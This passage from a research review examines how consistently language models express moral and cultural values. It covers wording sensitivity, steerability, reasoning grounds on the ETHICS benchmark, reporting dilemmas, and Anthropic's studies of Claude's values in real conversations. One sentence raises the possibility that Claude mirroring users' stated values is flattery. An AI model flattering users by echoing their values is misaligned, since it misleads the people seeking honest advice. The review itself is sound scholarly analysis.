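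When Röttger and colleagues forced a choice, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions depending on the wording. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a side. On about a third of the propositions, the usual verdict changed from agreement in the quiz to disagreement in the written pieces, and never the reverse. Random answers would have changed in both directions, so the quiz format probably biased the models toward agreeing, which researchers can measure and correct.

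Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, applied the argument to culture. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on three assumptions behind most survey comparisons:

- *Stability*: a model's answers stay the same when only the presentation of the question changes.
- *Extrapolability*: a model that resembles a culture on some values also resembles it on others.
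- *Steerability*: a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given culture do.

One test of stability used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversing the order of the answer options and asking models for either the number or the text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data, so presentation can matter as much as nationality. But that figure covers opinions of all kinds. For sex before marriage, the standard deviation between countries is about 0.23 on the same scale, so a shift large enough to hide national differences on an average question might not hide them on a contested moral one.

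A second test of stability used job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as an individualist and a collectivist version, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues then had the models rate the letters, varying whether they rated the two letters together or separately, how many points the scale had, whether they gave reasons first, and whether they acted as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. In 13 of the 24 combinations of these four changes and six dimensions, the ratings shifted by an amount that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

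Not all of these changes are trivial. Giving reasons first can improve a model's answers, as it did when models forecast national opinion. Preferring a collectivist cover letter is also very different from making a moral judgment.

To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire in the role of people from 13 countries. They grouped the 65 countries by all six dimensions, then by only some of them, and compared the groupings. When they used few dimensions, the groupings matched hardly better than chance. But the same happened with the real countries' data, so the fault lies in inferring from a few dimensions, not in the models. Germans resemble Britons in their views on homosexuality but not on abortion, and that doesn't mean Germans have no stable morality.

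To test steerability, they asked the models to answer as people from 15 countries and calculated

ratio = (average distance between models and countries) / (average distance between countries).

The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt from earlier research and 1.94 with software-optimized prompts. By this measure, people in any other country were a better guide to a country's opinions than a model role-playing as its people.

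The higher figure, 6.14, looks wrong. If country averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries typically differ by about √2 × 0.114 = 0.16 on a question. A distance 6.14 times as large is 0.99, almost the full length of the scale, and random answers would give a ratio of only 2 to 3. A coding error may have inflated the 6.14 figure. The ratio of 1.94 is more plausible, although it also compares single answers with averages of many people. Newer models that estimated percentages instead of giving single answers placed countries much more accurately on the cultural map.

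Khan and colleagues also reexamined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o favored some countries. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. The forced choices in the Moral Machine have the same problem. GPT-4o's leaning might still matter if it had to allocate scarce aid, but it is a poor summary of the model's judgment about the value of lives.

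The researchers recommend registering study designs in advance, so that nobody can choose the format that gives the most striking result. They do not conclude that cultural comparisons are fundamentally invalid.

### What averaging over wordings can repair

Other studies found models more consistent than this. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. The models answered fairly consistently across paraphrases, answer formats and four languages, but were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. So models' answers are probably least stable on the contested items, where the three views make different predictions.

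Models may become more consistent with size and post-training. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared models' choices in everyday dilemmas before and after the prompt revealed which values each option served. Larger models generally changed their choices less often, and so did post-trained models, with one exception among the Llama models.

Researchers can also average out the effects of wording. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas built on Gert's ten moral rules. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They gave each model every dilemma 60 times, ten for each combination of three question forms and two answer orders. For 19 of the 22 models, the typical probability of breaking the rule was below one half, and most companies' newer models kept to the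 rules more firmly than their older ones. No single phrasing can explain these results, so they count against the claim that models have no stable moral tendencies.

Models also lean Western on the cultural map when prompts are reworded. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found that friendly and combative prompts both moved models, on average, further toward secular and self-expression values. For homosexuality, the median noise-to-signal ratio was 0.57, well below the level at which noise exceeds the differences between models.

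### What averaging leaves unrepaired

A model's average rating can look like a moderate opinion even when none of its answers are moderate. Suppose a model rates abortion at 10 in half of the wordings and at 1 in the other half. Its average is 5.5, but so is the average of a model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half. Researchers need to report the spread of the answers along with the average to distinguish the two.

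Matching people's average answers doesn't guarantee a humanlike set of opinions either. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports that a small Mistral model's answers to 143 World Values Survey questions were about as close to American averages as one Western country's are to another's. The mean squared difference was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study then compared the correlations between answers to different questions. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, but the model was 1.62 from Americans because its answers were too strongly correlated. Some of the excess could be due to chance, since correlations from a limited number of model runs are noisier than those from 2,596 Americans.

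Averaging can also remove variation that belongs in a moral judgment. Sauter and Schirmer added details to their dilemmas that might reasonably change a verdict. They spelled out the consequences, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims relatives of the decision-maker. These details made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect on models, but in a survey of 132 people it had the smallest effect (8.3 points) and family ties had the largest (12.2 points).

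A model that agreed with people on the plain dilemmas did not necessarily revise its judgments as they did when the details changed. However, the survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so its figures for individual models are rough.

*Repertoires, Not Scores* takes this point further and argues that some instability is what cultural competence should look like. Many sociologists now think that people draw on different norms in different situations instead of applying fixed values everywhere. The paper therefore proposes a measure called persistence:

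persistence = (shift between meaningfully different contexts) / (shift between trivial rewordings).

If a model's verdict shifts by 12 points when the hostages are relatives and by 3 points when the answer options are swapped, its persistence is 4, the ratio of the two shifts. If the two shifts are equal, persistence is 1, and the model's changes of verdict are hard to tell from noise. Most cultural comparisons so far report only one of these shifts or neither.

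### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may consistently agree with people and still have a different morality. Two people can both condemn a broken promise, one because it betrayed trust and the other because it caused harm, and they may disagree about another case. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for such differences between people and models in 500 items from the ETHICS benchmark. Three people judged each item, and on three of the benchmark's five parts they also chose the grounds for their verdict from a list. Seven models did the same.

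Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the items. Their grounds for the verdicts matched people's much less closely. The table shows how much judges agreed on grounds within and between the groups. Where judges could choose several principles, the score is the number of principles both judges chose divided by the number at least one chose. The last column includes four smaller open models.

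| Grounds for the verdict | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles in cases about duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why someone deserves something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A person and a model thus chose the same grounds only slightly less often than two people did, which weakens the conclusion that models reason from an alien morality. The leading models agreed with each other more often, which is more striking. Their agreement fits the post-training view, since they come from three rival companies.

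The models' differences from people follow a pattern. In one item, a driver refuses to pay a toll because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people most often called the excuse irrelevant (38%), while the leading models most often called it morally wrong (57%). Models also appealed to promise-keeping much less than people did, and appealed more to harm, respect and justice.

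Models may condemn broken promises only because they hurt or insult someone. Promise-keeping is on every list of common morality, so this would be a gap in what models share with people. Such a model might excuse breaking a promise to a person who has died. Machidon and colleagues did not test whether models' verdicts differ in such cases. The reason a model or a person gives may also play no part in producing the verdict.

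All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so the study can't show whether the models' grounds are Western. One item suggests how culture might matter. The annotators thought a man who sells someone a nice truck can reasonably expect the customer to recommend him, which is a form of reciprocity, but the three leading models thought he couldn't expect this.

### What is right, what people do and what a model chooses

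Survey questions cover what is justifiable, but users also ask what they should expect from others and what to do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates these questions. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The paper tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, on whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would report it. The scenarios also had four levels of severity and several wordings, for a total of 1,296 prompts.

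The models nearly always called reporting right, whoever the culprit was. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often for friends and relatives than for strangers. Their own decisions matched their moral judgments, with reporting rates above 90% on average. Words about loyalty were common in the models' explanations of what people would do, but rarer in explanations of their own judgments and decisions.

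A model can correctly predict that people will value loyalty and still give it little weight, just as it can predict Nigerian opinion on homosexuality without giving the same judgment itself. The study calls giving loyalty little weight "culturally selective" because duties to relatives count for more in parts of East and South Asia. Confucius, who thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, would have disagreed with most of the models' decisions. Comparisons of differently trained OLMo models suggest that post-training sometimes widens the gap between "should" and "would".

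The study doesn't show that this policy is Western. The prompts were in English and named no country, and people in many countries may also call reporting right and then fail to do it. In the small human check, four annotators judged whether the witness *should* report across 80 scenarios, but the study used their answers to check predictions of what people *would* do.

"Do you report it?" is also still a test question for a chatbot, which has no real brother to protect. Even in people, stated values only weakly predict choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang and colleagues found that scores on a values questionnaire correlated with choices in practical scenarios at only 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models.

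### Values in real conversations

Studying ordinary use avoids the artificiality of tests. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, began with 700,000 anonymized conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude itself read the conversations and listed the values each response expressed. If a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels in a sample.

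The researchers found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These are the virtues of a good employee and have little bearing on abortion or divorce. Every one of Schwartz's ten values had some counterpart on the list, but most of the 3,307 were very rare, including some clearly tied to a particular culture, such as "filial piety".

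The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. In about 43% of conversations, Claude supported the values the user expressed. It resisted them in about 5%, mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content. When Claude was supportive and the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value 20% of the time. A user who writes about duty to parents may therefore get advice that appeals to that duty. This could be cultural sensitivity or flattery, but either way it doesn't show what Claude would have advised if the user hadn't mentioned it.

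The study provides little evidence about cultures, because it doesn't compare countries and its short English labels may lose distinctions that matter in other languages. The labels also don't show what a response concluded. Advice about a bad marriage could express honesty and compassion whether it recommended staying or leaving. Using Claude as the judge may also bias the results, because a model trained to be helpful may identify helpfulness too readily.

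Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, does compare languages. It covers 309,815 conversations, divided equally among 20 languages and three newer models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). The researchers reduced the many values to four scales, such as warmth versus rigor, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. A Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who show Claude the same business plan may therefore form different opinions of it.

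These differences concern Claude's manner more than its moral verdicts, and all four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in its values. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. Claude may be adapting to each language's conventions, or its training may work less well in languages with less data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask speakers of each language what they want and test Claude on the same moral questions in each one.

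### Weaknesses in the human data

The human survey data also has faults, and the larger ones would remain however many people took part. Random sampling error is small. If answers on the ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 3, the average of about 1,500 respondents (the size of the German and Iranian samples) has a standard error of only about 0.08.

A country's average can describe almost nobody who lives there. If half of a population rates abortion at 1 and the other half at 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 or 6 is close to that average but matches nobody's actual rating, while a model that answers 10 is far from the average but agrees with half the population. Real countries are less divided than this, but in Zhang and colleagues' data, individuals still differed from one another more than national averages did. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor,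 2026) proposes a method that explicitly represents variation within a group, which helps to show whether a model reflects that variation.

Some of the people in these studies also represent their countries poorly. The Moral Machine, the trolley experiment in 42 countries and the moral questionnaire that Zewail and colleagues used all relied on online volunteers. If volunteers in Cairo are younger and better educated than other Egyptians, a model could match their answers well and still be wrong about Egyptians in general.

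Respondents may also give the answer that seems acceptable instead of their own view, particularly in the World Values Survey, where an interviewer often records the answer. People who accept homosexuality have a reason to hide that view where it is a crime, as do people who disapprove of it in Sweden, which would make countries look further apart than they are. Condemning bribery is the acceptable answer everywhere, so the survey may overstate how much people agree about it, and some of the evidence for a common morality could just be agreement on what to tell an interviewer. People probably hide unacceptable views in their writing too, and models learn from that writing, so a model can match public statements about bribery without matching what people privately think of it.

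Finally, surveys go out of date. Acceptance of homosexuality in Britain grew by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 1981 and 2022. In a country that changed at the same pace, a survey from 2018 would understate acceptance in 2026 by about ten points. A new model could therefore look more liberal than the public partly because public opinion has changed since the interviews. The survey would instead overstate acceptance in a country that had become more conservative, and the error would be small where opinion is stable, as it is on bribery in Britain.
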